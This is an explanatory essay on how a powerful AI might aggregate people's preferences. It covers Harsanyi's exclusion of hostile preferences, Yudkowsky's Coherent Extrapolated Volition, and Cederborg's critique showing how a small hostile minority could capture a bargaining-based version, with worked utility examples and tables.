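Under some normalisations, a spoiler who opposes everybody can do less damage to each person than a spoiler who opposes only one. Suppose 100 people each have a utility that runs from 0 to 1, and they all share the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. The sum of their utilities runs from 0 to 100, so range normalisation divides the spoiler's utility by 100, and everyone else's preferences keep 99% of their weight. Range normalisation doesn't help Lena against her own spoiler, whose utility has the same range as hers.

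Demski thought people forming a coalition would have no reason to let a spoiler in. They may be unable to keep one out if an agreement needs everyone's consent, which is a problem for bargaining. He mentioned a version of Harsanyi's theorem that allows negative weights and so lets a group treat some agents as outsiders, but he thought a weight of zero would probably be enough. Giving Lena's spoiler a weight of −1 would count Lena's preferences twice, once through her own utility and once through the spoiler's. She would then have more say than someone without enemies, which would give people a reason to make enemies.

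Giving a real person zero weight is harsh, because he also wants things like food and housing. The man from the lawsuit shouldn't lose his claim to those because he wants Lena's bakery to fail. Harsanyi's exclusion gives zero weight to his hostility and full weight to everything else he wants. A pure spoiler wants nothing for itself, so excluding its hostility leaves nothing to count. If we exclude hostility before looking for Pareto improvements, the bakery can again count as a Pareto improvement, provided it makes nobody's own life worse.

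## Would people want kinder things for others if they knew more and thought longer?

If people dropped their hostile preferences on their own, nobody would have to filter those preferences out. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, hoped that most people would drop them if they knew enough and thought long enough. An AI that followed his proposal, CEV, would then have no reason to hurt Lena on behalf of the man who lost his lawsuit to her, because the man would no longer want it to.

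### How CEV extrapolates a wish

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and CEV is meant to find everyone's volition on much harder questions. To do so, the AI models people as they would be after four changes.

The simplest change is that they know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond. They also think faster, which includes thinking longer and more cleverly. The man from the lawsuit may know every fact about his case and still need another week of thought to see that he lost because of his own lawyer.

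The third change is that people become more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that his real reason is that he hates Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Harsanyi would also leave it out, but his reason is what we owe to other people, while Yudkowsky's is Fred's own standards.

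Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". The AI predicts how they would influence one another over many years, because someone who made every decision in isolation would lack the company and arguments that make people kinder.

Yudkowsky thought that ordinary people acting on a friend's behalf should stop short of this, at the point where the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at predicting what others would want if they knew more and too fond of running their lives "for their own good". Otherwise, Lena's mother could claim that a wiser Lena would stay an accountant.

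### Acting only where wishes agree

The AI would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia page that Yudkowsky helped write, gives the example of people who agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone.

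Yudkowsky expected kind wishes to find more agreement than hateful ones. Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India want opposite things, so their wishes would cancel out, whereas the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would add up.

Whether hatreds cancel in a sum of total utilities depends on how strong they are and who hates whom. Suppose two groups of equal size give each other's personal utility a weight of −0.5. The sum is then 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂, which ranks outcomes as if neither group hated the other. With weights of −2, the sum is −v₁ − v₂, which is highest when both groups are miserable. Hatreds also add up when many people dislike the same person, as Nora's 100 critics do.

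CEV would protect Nora better than a plain sum would, because she would object strongly to losing her holiday, her critics' dislike is mild, and cancelling a holiday should take more agreement than leaving it alone. But Yudkowsky gave no numbers for these, and he had stopped treating the rules as essential before he published the essay. He worried that a system that always required compromise could never drop that requirement, so he wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to rewrite the rules. Whether Nora kept her holiday would then depend mostly on whether her critics became kinder.

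### Why include everyone?

Yudkowsky didn't think an AI's programmers deserved a bigger vote than anyone else. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build the first powerful AI and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would advise them to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, not only their own side's. They couldn't expect him to extrapolate only Muslims' wishes, so they would give him the same advice, and he thought he should follow it.

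Arbital adds that people who disagree about values can still agree on a method, just as two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can both accept an experiment, especially before they know the result. Lena can't give strangers a good reason to extrapolate only her values, and neither can anyone else. Extrapolating the values of everyone alive is therefore a natural Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. It also gives people less reason to fight over who controls the AI.

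Young children and uncontacted tribes can't object to being left out, but they would count because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. Animals and the dead would not count directly, though the AI could still include them if most people would want that after reflection.

A commenter on the page doubted that equal weights are an obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. Equal weights would take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter accepted that economic growth might let everyone live a happy, ordinary life. But many people also have preferences about the world beyond their own lives, and growth can't satisfy all of those, because they conflict.

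### What if most people stay selfish?

Yudkowsky admitted that perhaps only 20% of people would turn out to be kind. A selfish majority wouldn't vote to harm itself, but it might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He guessed that most people wish to be better, but called his evidence for this worthless.

He refused to solve the problem with a list of rights. He expected that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong, and he thought that fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. One safeguard he considered was a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can approve it or stop the AI but can't change anything.

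Arbital describes a more elaborate check, for a scenario in which 90% of people would, even after extrapolation, allow the enslavement of artificial people as long as they were among the owners.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project, who can accept or reject the first result but not amend it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
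4. The extrapolated contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

People who would ignore everyone else have little ground to complain if the AI ignores them. But the third step brings back the filter that CEV seemed to make unnecessary, and this version is stricter than Harsanyi's because it removes indifference to others as well as hostility. The contributors' veto also gives programmers and funders the extra say that Yudkowsky wanted to deny them.

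Yudkowsky has had doubts about CEV from the start. In 2004 he wrote that he might scrap it within a year, and that he wasn't sure extrapolation would bring out the best in people. Arbital recommends giving the first powerful AI a limited task rather than CEV as its goal. In 2023, after a critic found a serious flaw in a parliamentary version of CEV, Yudkowsky wrote that humans of present intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

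### Reasons to expect less hatred

Much hostility rests on mistakes. In one of Arbital's examples, a man wants to outlaw green shoes and believes he means well. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would notice how bitter he is towards people who wear them and change his mind.

For some motives, the experiments on hostility and giving support the idea that people would want kinder things for others if they knew more. People treated others worse when they feared an attack, hadn't heard a good excuse for the other person's behavior, or could avoid learning how their own choices affected others.

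But learning more can strengthen a grudge. If the man from the lawsuit only suspects that Lena lied in court, and she did, finding out will make him angrier. Envy needn't involve a mistake either, since Lena's former classmate may know exactly what she earns and how she got her job, and still envy her.

For hostility of this kind, CEV relies on people's wish to be better. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something nicer, and that the idea of something nicer came from a human mind. CEV is meant to find such ideas and build on them. This is a good reply to someone who thinks humans have no decent standards, but it doesn't show how many people would rather live up to those standards than keep their grudges.

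### Reasons to expect hatred to survive

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that most people want to examine their values. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), he argues that many alignment researchers picture people as unsure about morality and eager to correct their views by reasoning. He thinks this describes moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but few others. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he suggests that most people's morality comes largely from competing for status within a group. Members gain respect by living up to the group's values, and they sometimes push those values to terrible extremes.

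If Dai is right, growing up farther together could make people crueller. Suppose the man from the lawsuit belongs to a club that admires its members for despising Lena. More time with the club would deepen his hostility, and more intelligence might just help him argue for it. Yudkowsky allows the AI to disregard social influences that people wouldn't want it to extrapolate, but this helps only if the man would rather be free of the club's influence.

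Some people may also approve of their own cruelty. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a series of online notes, Althaus worries most about malevolent traits such as sadism, and about fanatical ideologies. Some sadists would get rid of their urges if they could, but others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. Fanatics regard doubt as evil, so they may refuse to reflect at all. Althaus thinks that fanatics with a powerful AI might use it to make the world fit their beliefs instead of checking whether those beliefs are true.

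In a pilot study that Althaus mentions, 22% of religious participants agreed, at least tentatively, that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners. But these participants may not have thought about what endless torment would be like, or which of their friends would count as sinners. CEV would be based on what they would want after considering things like these.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a more general reason to doubt that people would end up agreeing. They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever directions they take, but after 100 miles even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so the fairly close similarity of people's values now is weak evidence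 that they would stay similar.

Some of the present agreement also comes from goods like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any goal. Lena's neighbour wants her to get what she wants, and another friend just wants her to be happy. If she falls ill, both want her to recover. They would disagree if an AI could put her in a state of permanent bliss that she didn't want. Many people also conform because others penalize unpopular views. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If an AI extrapolated what people would want without such pressures, they might agree less.

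Optimists can point to moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that we rate modern values highly because we grew up with them, and that history could easily have gone another way. Mistreated groups also won many of these improvements by speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do. Future digital minds may not either, if their designers make them enjoy serving and never complain.

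However, the two authors ask whether most people with power would come to understand what is truly good and be motivated to bring it about. Lena needs much less than that. Two people's values could diverge widely, one towards a life of pleasure and the other towards a life of prayer, and both could still want the man from the lawsuit to leave her alone. Divergence is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that CEV will produce a detailed plan for the future.

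It would still matter a lot if one person's values could be extrapolated along different paths to different results. The man might forgive Lena if he talked to her first, but become her lifelong enemy if he first met others who had lost to her in court. People who like to reflect would plausibly keep doing so until the order in which they heard things stopped affecting their values, since most people don't want it to. But Dai's point is that many people don't like to reflect. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should predict a range of possible outcomes and leave people's options open where these differ. If forgiveness and hatred are both likely, the AI would do nothing about the bakery, which is good enough for Lena.

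### Studies of people who want to change, deliberate or meet

No experiment can show what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, but researchers have studied weaker versions of CEV's steps. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own personality traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, and asked 958 people who knew them well the same about them. Both groups wanted less change in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety and sociability, even after adjusting for current ratings on each trait. Participants' wish to improve a trait also depended less on how much room for improvement they had when the trait was a moral one.

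This is a problem for CEV's third step, because the people who most need to become kinder may not be the ones who want to. But people can want compassion less than calm and still want it, and Yudkowsky would let even a mild wish grow under extrapolation. The participants also answered as they were, without extrapolation. Few had just seen a printout of their own emotions, from which someone might discover that he was less fair than he thought.

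In deliberative polls, people come closer to thinking longer and growing up farther together. Organisers gather a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them talk in moderated groups and question experts. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) report on 523 American voters who did this over a long weekend in 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Participants also came to feel more warmly towards the other party. A control group that didn't deliberate changed much less.

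The setting probably explains part of this. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) had about 60 people from a liberal city and a conservative city in Colorado discuss subjects such as climate change and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in the views they gave privately afterwards. So deliberation can push people in either direction, depending on whom they talk to, and an AI that extrapolated humanity would have to decide who talks to whom. Both studies were also very short compared with the years of growth that Yudkowsky imagined, and they measured opinions about policy, which can change without a change in how much people care about others. Somebody can come to favour milder immigration rules, for example, without caring more about immigrants.

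Studies of contact between groups are more directly about hostility. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it, with a correlation of about −0.21. Contact would then account for about 4% of the variation in prejudice between people, and some of the correlation may arise because prejudiced people avoid contact.

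*The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green, 2019) found 27 experiments that assigned contact between groups at random and measured its effects at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by about 0.39 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for racial or ethnic prejudice, and none of the experiments tested that kind of prejudice in people over 25.

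In *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, Salma Mousa (2020) randomly assigned displaced Christians to football teams that were either all Christian or partly Muslim. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to train with Muslims six months later, but they were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. Contact seems to have changed how they treated the Muslims they played with more than how they treated Muslims in general.

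A few months of football is a far smaller intervention than the one imagined in CEV, so larger effects are possible. But these studies measure average effects, which would still be positive if contact made most people less hostile and left a committed sadist unchanged. They are therefore better evidence that ordinary prejudice would shrink than that everyone would become kind.

### Extrapolating only a selected group

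If some people would stay cruel, one could extrapolate only the values of people who probably wouldn't. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay written under the name Phlebas, suggests starting with Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners to keep the group politically neutral.

Part of the case is practical, since the AI may need a detailed scan of every brain it extrapolates, and scanning billions of people would be enormously expensive even if they all agreed. A small group of similar people would also contradict one another less, so the AI would be more likely to find wishes they share. Phlebas expects the prizewinners to be kinder than average because it takes good character to devote one's life to science. Phlebas also thinks the unfairness of leaving people out matters very little compared with the joy and suffering at stake, especially as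 the group might later decide to include everybody.

An early commenter pointed out that Nobel Prize winners differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which CEV already adds for everyone, and saw no reason to think great scientists are especially good people. Readers also discussed the Pope and the Dalai Lama, whom many people might think of first, but several thought being an obvious choice didn't make someone a good one.

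In 2004, Yudkowsky had rejected the general idea of having an AI choose wise people. He argued that the AI would need a definition of wisdom, and that if the programmers supplied it, they would be taking over the world by proxy. He also argued that if even the best people weren't good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and if it could do that for them, it could do it for everyone.

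Phlebas answers the comparison with al-Qaeda by denying that both sides deserve the same rule. Phlebas would rather al-Qaeda extrapolated all of humanity than its own clerics, but also thinks extrapolating Nobel Prize winners would be better than extrapolating all of humanity. These judgements are consistent, but the al-Qaeda programmers could say the same about their clerics. Phlebas's position gives people who distrust the choice of Nobel Prize winners no reason to accept it, so it loses the main advantage that Arbital claims for including everyone.

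Phlebas also claims that if a universal version is harder to program well, a selective version might more accurately identify what humanity as a whole wants. A critic called wedrifid replied that if a smaller group were a useful shortcut, a competent AI could work that out for itself. Phlebas agreed that this was likely but not certain.

Another commenter suggested using a random sample, or volunteers who had passed a test that screens out sociopaths. A random sample of 10,000 people would avoid much of the cost of scanning everyone without favouring anyone, since the share of the sample holding any view would be within about one percentage point of the share of humanity holding it. But if 1% of humanity would still want others to suffer after extrapolation, so would about 100 of the 10,000. The screening test could remove some of them, as long as they didn't know how to pass it.

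## Can a small hostile minority capture a target that everyone bargains over?

A hostile 1% of humanity would lose if an AI simply counted votes, but might do much better if the AI let people bargain, because what someone can get from a bargain depends on what the others fear will happen if talks fail. A version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) published in 2016 relied on this kind of bargaining, and in 2023 a critic showed that a few fanatics could take it over.

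### A parliament of delegates

The bargaining idea was proposed for a different problem, that of how one person should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggests that she imagine a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates trade support on different issues, and she does what the parliament decides. If she gives egoism a probability of 90% and utilitarianism 10%, in his example, the parliament would mostly let her live selfishly, but the utilitarian delegates might concede every other issue in exchange for her donating part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

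In an ordinary vote, the egoists would have no reason to trade, since they would always win. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group then seems to have some chance, which gives the larger group a reason to compromise. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates don't know this.

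Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her 100 delegates care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. The other 60 think it would be wrong to eat the pie, and ten of them object just as strongly to the clams. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, so the delegates would probably agree on it to avoid the risk of something worse. Newberry and Ord argue that such a parliament resists fanaticism, because a theory doesn't get more delegates, and so can't gain influence, just by claiming that the stakes are enormous.

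Arbital applied the parliament to CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. The appeal was again that a minority could protect what it cares about most. For example, most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly objected could use its influence to prevent that harm.

If the delegates can't agree on anything, each votes for whatever its own person wants most. The lottery then in effect lets one randomly chosen person decide everything, so critics call it a random-dictator baseline, where "baseline" means what the participants expect if talks fail.

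### How a few fanatics could win

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They aren't bluffing, because they sincerely believe that heretics deserve it. His argument has five steps:

1. If talks fail, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise, because that is what the fanatics want.
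2. All the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so the heretics' delegates see a small chance of the worst punishment.
3. The fanatics would give up that small chance in return for a lesser punishment that is nearly certain.
4. The heretics would rather have the lesser punishment than risk the worst one.
5. Nearly all the delegates therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and it wins.

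Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics and the rest are heretics. The heretics give their favourite future a utility of 1, an empty future 0, the lesser punishment −5 and the worst punishment −1,000. If they all have the same favourite future, the lottery gives them a 99% chance of it and a 1% chance of the worst punishment, which is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 to them. The fanatics give the worst punishment a utility of 1, the lesser punishment 0.5 and everything else 0, so the lottery is worth only 0.01 to them. Both groups therefore prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery. Every delegate has served its person as well as the rules allow, but 99% of people get a future they consider worse than an empty one.

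The other delegates would have been in no danger if they had refused to give way. The parliament actually counts votes in the ordinary way, so the fanatics' 1% would have lost to any option with broad support. The others give way only because the rules make them act as if a lottery decided the outcome.

The lesser punishment can be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse, and Cederborg thinks a clever AI always could. The worse the fanatics' favourite outcome is for other people, the more those people will give up to avoid it, so the fixed number of delegates doesn't limit the fanatics' influence as Newberry and Ord hoped. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, points out that this seldom matters for one person's moral uncertainty, because the delegates for the theories she finds plausible are unlikely to want to hurt one another,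 but that among billions of people, some certainly want to hurt others.

### How much the others would give up

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page and gave a simpler version of it. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. An ordinary person would then refuse a gamble between heaven and hell if the chance of hell were more than 1 in 101. The lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. They would rather get nothing, so they would let the hostile 1% use all the world's resources in exchange for not creating hell.

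If only 0.1% of people are hostile, the lottery is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 to the others. The hostile group can then make the others give up about a tenth of what they would otherwise have had, a fraction about 100 times the group's share of the population.

More generally, if a share p of people are hostile and hell is h times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − p) − ph to the others. They would give up at most the difference between this and 1, which is p(1 + h).

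| Share of people who are hostile | Hell 10 times as bad | Hell 100 times as bad | Hell 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | everything | everything |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% | everything |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% | everything |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Experiments can't tell us which row is closest to the truth, since they can't measure such small shares of people who want extreme harm.

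The table shows the worst deal that ordinary people would accept, and they might get a better one. The hostile 1% also have a reason to settle, because if talks fail, the lottery gives them only a 1% chance of creating hell. Suppose they value all the resources half as much as creating hell, and care about nothing else. They would prefer any deal that gives them more than 2% of the resources to the lottery. Both sides prefer any split that gives the hostile group between 2% and 100% to the lottery, so the outcome depends on how the two sides choose among those splits.

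Yudkowsky called the argument "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline", rather than relying on the hostile group to settle for little. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

### Nash bargaining and threats

Philosophers have also studied the moral parliament with formal bargaining theory, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) do in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The theory's best-known rule, from the mathematician John Nash, measures each person's gain over what she would get if talks failed, and picks the deal with the largest product of gains. Doubling one person's utility numbers doubles the product for every deal, so the same deal still wins and the rule doesn't need a common scale. But the result depends heavily on what happens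 if talks fail.

Suppose Yudkowsky's example has 100 people, one of them hostile. If the other 99 bargain as a single party, Nash's rule gives the hostile person just over half of the resources. If the gain of each of the 99 enters the product separately, he gets about 3%. His share grows as hell gets worse, and if hell is 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, he gets everything under either version.

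Nash's rule also rewards people who aren't hostile but are willing to make threats, as an example from Demski shows. Suppose Lena and the man from the lawsuit can share a dollar if they agree on how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. Nash's rule gives them 50 cents each. Now suppose that if talks fail, the man can also destroy $20 of Lena's money at no cost to himself. If they agree that he gets x dollars, he gains x, and Lena gains 1 − x plus the 20 she keeps. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their gains, x(21 − x), which grows as x rises to 1, so the man gets the whole dollar. A threat to destroy $1 would have been enough, and a threat to destroy 50 cents would have got him 75 cents.

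An alternative rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. It would still give the man about 95 cents.

The man may not care whether Lena loses $20. If he couldn't bargain with her, and destroying the money took even a little effort, he would leave it alone. So we can block threats like his with a baseline in which everyone does what they would do if bargaining were impossible. The random-dictator baseline does this, since a dictator who doesn't want a hell has no reason to create one. But a fanatic who wants a hell would create one even if he had nobody to bargain with.

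A policy of never giving in fails for the same reason. Someone who only wants the dollar gains nothing by threatening a person who won't pay, but a sincere fanatic will vote for hell whether or not anyone would pay him not to.

Rules that ignore threats but respect sincere hostility also give people a reason to become hostile, or to pretend to be. Demski worried that people would lie about their preferences, or even change them, to get a better deal. An AI that understood people well enough to extrapolate their wishes should catch the liars. People who had trained themselves to hate would be harder to deal with, unless extrapolation undid the training.

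### Changing what happens if talks fail

Dropping the lottery and telling the delegates that the majority wins would take away the fanatics' power, but it would also let any 51% who agreed with one another do whatever they liked to the other 49%. Cederborg notes that this majority could have the AI hurt the minority as much as possible even if it cared very little about doing so. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war might deter the majority, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk. The lottery protects the minority in this case, because a majority that barely cares about hurting them would back down rather than risk losing everything else it wants.

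Another option is to give everyone an equal share of the world's resources if talks fail, but this protects people only if nobody may use their share to hurt others. Yudkowsky's figure of 100 can also mean that a hostile person can do 100 units of harm with resources that would give someone else 1 unit of good. With 1% of the resources, the hostile group could then do 1 unit of harm, while the other 99% of the resources produced 0.99 units of good. The others would be left with −0.01, the same as in the lottery.

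| What happens if talks fail | Value to everyone else, with 1% hostile and hell 100 times as bad | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| One random person decides everything | −0.01 | The hostile 1% can demand everything |
| Equal shares, with no limits on their use | −0.01 | The hostile 1% can demand everything |
| Equal shares, with harm to others forbidden | 0.99 | Someone has to define harm |
| The majority decides | 1 | Any solid majority can mistreat the rest |
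| Nobody builds the AI | Their present lives | One person may be able to veto every plan |

The last row comes from a proposal to keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements on a world without the AI. This rules out hell, which would make its victims worse off. Cederborg objects that it also rules out every other plan. Among billions of people, somebody will think an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is so immoral that having no AI would be better. The heretics will refuse to be punished, so every plan would make someone worse off by their own standards.

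One of Cederborg's readers thought that fanatics would accept a plan if they got enough of what they wanted in return. Suppose a machine can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who minds each cake that a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, he is two cakes better off on balance and everyone gains. This works for fanatics who are willing to trade, as most probably are. Cederborg answered that some people put their moral convictions above any amount of cake, and that one such person is enough to block every plan.

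The reader came to agree, and suggested using a world where the AI exists but does nothing as the baseline for comparing plans. Someone who objected to the AI's existence would then have no reason to prefer the baseline. Cederborg replied that another fanatic might not object to an idle AI, but would object as soon as it did anything except punish heretics.

Excluding hostile preferences, as Harsanyi does, before looking for Pareto improvements would remove many vetoes but not all of them. Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion who want to use the same stones to rebuild two different temples. Neither wishes anyone harm, but each thinks an AI that rebuilds the wrong temple is unfit to be in charge, and would rather have no AI. So a workable rule has to overrule some sincere objections that aren't hostile, and therefore can't give everyone a veto.

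### Adding up utilities instead

A sum of utilities doesn't need a baseline, because nobody bargains. Suppose the AI scales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and takes the average. In Yudkowsky's example, heaven gets 1 from 99% of people and 0 from the rest, so heaven scores 0.99 and hell scores 0.01. Making hell worse doesn't help the hostile group, because hell is already at the bottom of everyone else's scale.

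However, including hell on the scale leaves little room for differences between other outcomes. If hell is 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, an ordinary person gives an empty future a score of about 0.999, leaving only 0.001 of her scale for the difference between nothing and heaven. Suppose the hostile 1% give a score of 0.5 to a future in which they get all the resources but create no hell. If everyone else scores that future the same as an empty one, its total is 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.994, which beats heaven's 0.99. The future with the highest total is never hell, but it can be one in which the hostile minority gets all the resources.

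This advantage disappears if the hostile people dread something equally terrible for themselves, because their scales are then just as compressed. It also disappears if we remove hell from the options before scaling, since the difference between nothing and heaven then takes up an ordinary person's whole scale. Range normalisation is therefore much safer than the lottery, but it works better with a filter.

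Variance normalisation has a more serious problem, which Cederborg illustrates with a man who cares about only one of the AI's options and considers all the others equally bad. His utilities have a tiny variance, so the rule multiplies them by a huge factor. If there are N options and each counts equally towards the variance, the gap between his favourite and the rest becomes about √N. With a trillion options, that gap is a million. For someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is only 2, so the man outvotes nearly 500,000 such people. With 10²¹ options, he would outvote more of them than there are people alive.

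The man only has to be extremely single-minded to take over, not hostile, though what he wants might be terrible for everyone else. A defender of variance normalisation could give less weight to options that differ only in trivial details, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and that choice could decide who controls the AI.

### Does every AI that serves a group have this problem?

Cederborg's 2025 argument goes beyond the lottery, claiming that any AI that does what a group wants is dangerous for individuals, however it works out what the group wants. A person called Steve has almost no influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts, because billions of other people decide that. If the AI comes to want to hurt him, other constraints probably won't protect him, because a clever AI will be good at getting round them.

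To show that the problem doesn't require hatred, Cederborg imagines that Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer that he didn't like it, though they feel no more strongly about it than he does, and nobody cares about individual autonomy. Cederborg says an AI that does what the group wants would have to change Dave's mind.

Cederborg argues that a group has no wishes of its own until somebody chooses a rule for combining its members' wishes, so people shouldn't assume that a group would object if its AI mistreated a member. He compares this to a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer and let his body die. Doing what the man wants would kill all his cells, and nobody would take that as evidence of having misunderstood him. Similarly, an AI could follow a group's wishes perfectly and still harm the people in it.

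Cederborg is right that serving a group doesn't guarantee safety for each member, as Nora's critics also show. His further claim that Steve has no reason to expect help rather than harm seems too strong, since more people will pay to help a stranger than to hurt one. Steve has much more to fear if the rule gives extra power to those who want to hurt people. Cederborg's argument also depends partly on what counts as a group's AI. His own solution gives each person a say over the preferences that concern her, but it still uses everyone's wishes, and many people would call the result an AI that serves the group.

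One reply to Cederborg's argument is that hatred may not survive extrapolation. The reader who proposed the cakes suggested that "heretic" might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe. Cederborg answered that punishing heretics can be a basic value rather than a mistaken belief, and that one person among billions who kept that value might be enough to block every Pareto improvement. The reader gave only a 20% chance that such convictions would disappear.

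If the baseline is a random-dictator lottery, it matters how many people stay hostile after extrapolation. Suppose that 1% of people are hostile now and extrapolation removes the hostility of 99 in every 100 of them, leaving 0.01%. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the most that everyone else would give up to avoid the lottery falls from everything to about 1%. If hell is 10,000 times as bad, they would still give up everything. Extrapolation would therefore have to remove almost all hostility to make this baseline safe.

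Another reply is that nobody is likely to start with such an AI. Early systems will probably follow instructions, and the people who give those instructions can change course if a plan looks bad. Arbital likewise treats CEV as something people might agree in advance to try after a more limited AI has removed the immediate danger. That would leave time to find flaws like the one in the lottery.

That time could be short, however, and Cederborg thinks that even shutting down every competing AI project might not add much to it. Flaws like the parliament's can also go unnoticed for years, since his criticism came seven years after the 2016 proposal. A reviewer of his 2023 post added that an AI's early goals may persist even if people later try to change them, but doubted that a superintelligent AI would have goals as tidy as a parliament's. An AI that follows instructions also still needs someone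 to give them. If many people share control of it, they will need a rule for settling disagreements, and a lottery might appeal to them, as it did to Bostrom, because it stops the majority from ignoring everyone else.

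## How do the candidate rules for a shared AI compare?

People who share control of an AI could have it maximise a sum of their utilities instead of bargaining or drawing lots, but they would have to agree on what goes into the sum. A group of three shows how much depends on that. Ann cares only about herself. Ben cares about Ann and Cal as much as he cares about himself. Cal gives Ann's personal utility a caring weight of −1, so he minds each unit she gains as much as he enjoys one of his own. If Ben cares about the others' personal utilities, the three total utilities are

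U(Ann) = v(Ann),

U(Ben) = v(Ann) + v(Ben) + v(Cal),

U(Cal) = v(Cal) − v(Ann).

They add up to v(Ann) + v(Ben) + 2v(Cal). Ann keeps a weight of 1 because Ben's goodwill towards her cancels Cal's hostility. Cal gets a weight of 2 because Ben likes him and nobody dislikes him.

Ann does worse if Ben cares about the others' total utilities, because Cal's total includes a grudge against her. Ben gains v(Ann) through Ann and loses the same amount through Cal, which leaves him with v(Ben) + v(Cal). The sum becomes v(Ben) + 2v(Cal), which gives Ann's life no weight, so an AI that maximised it would let her starve if that made Cal's dinner slightly better.

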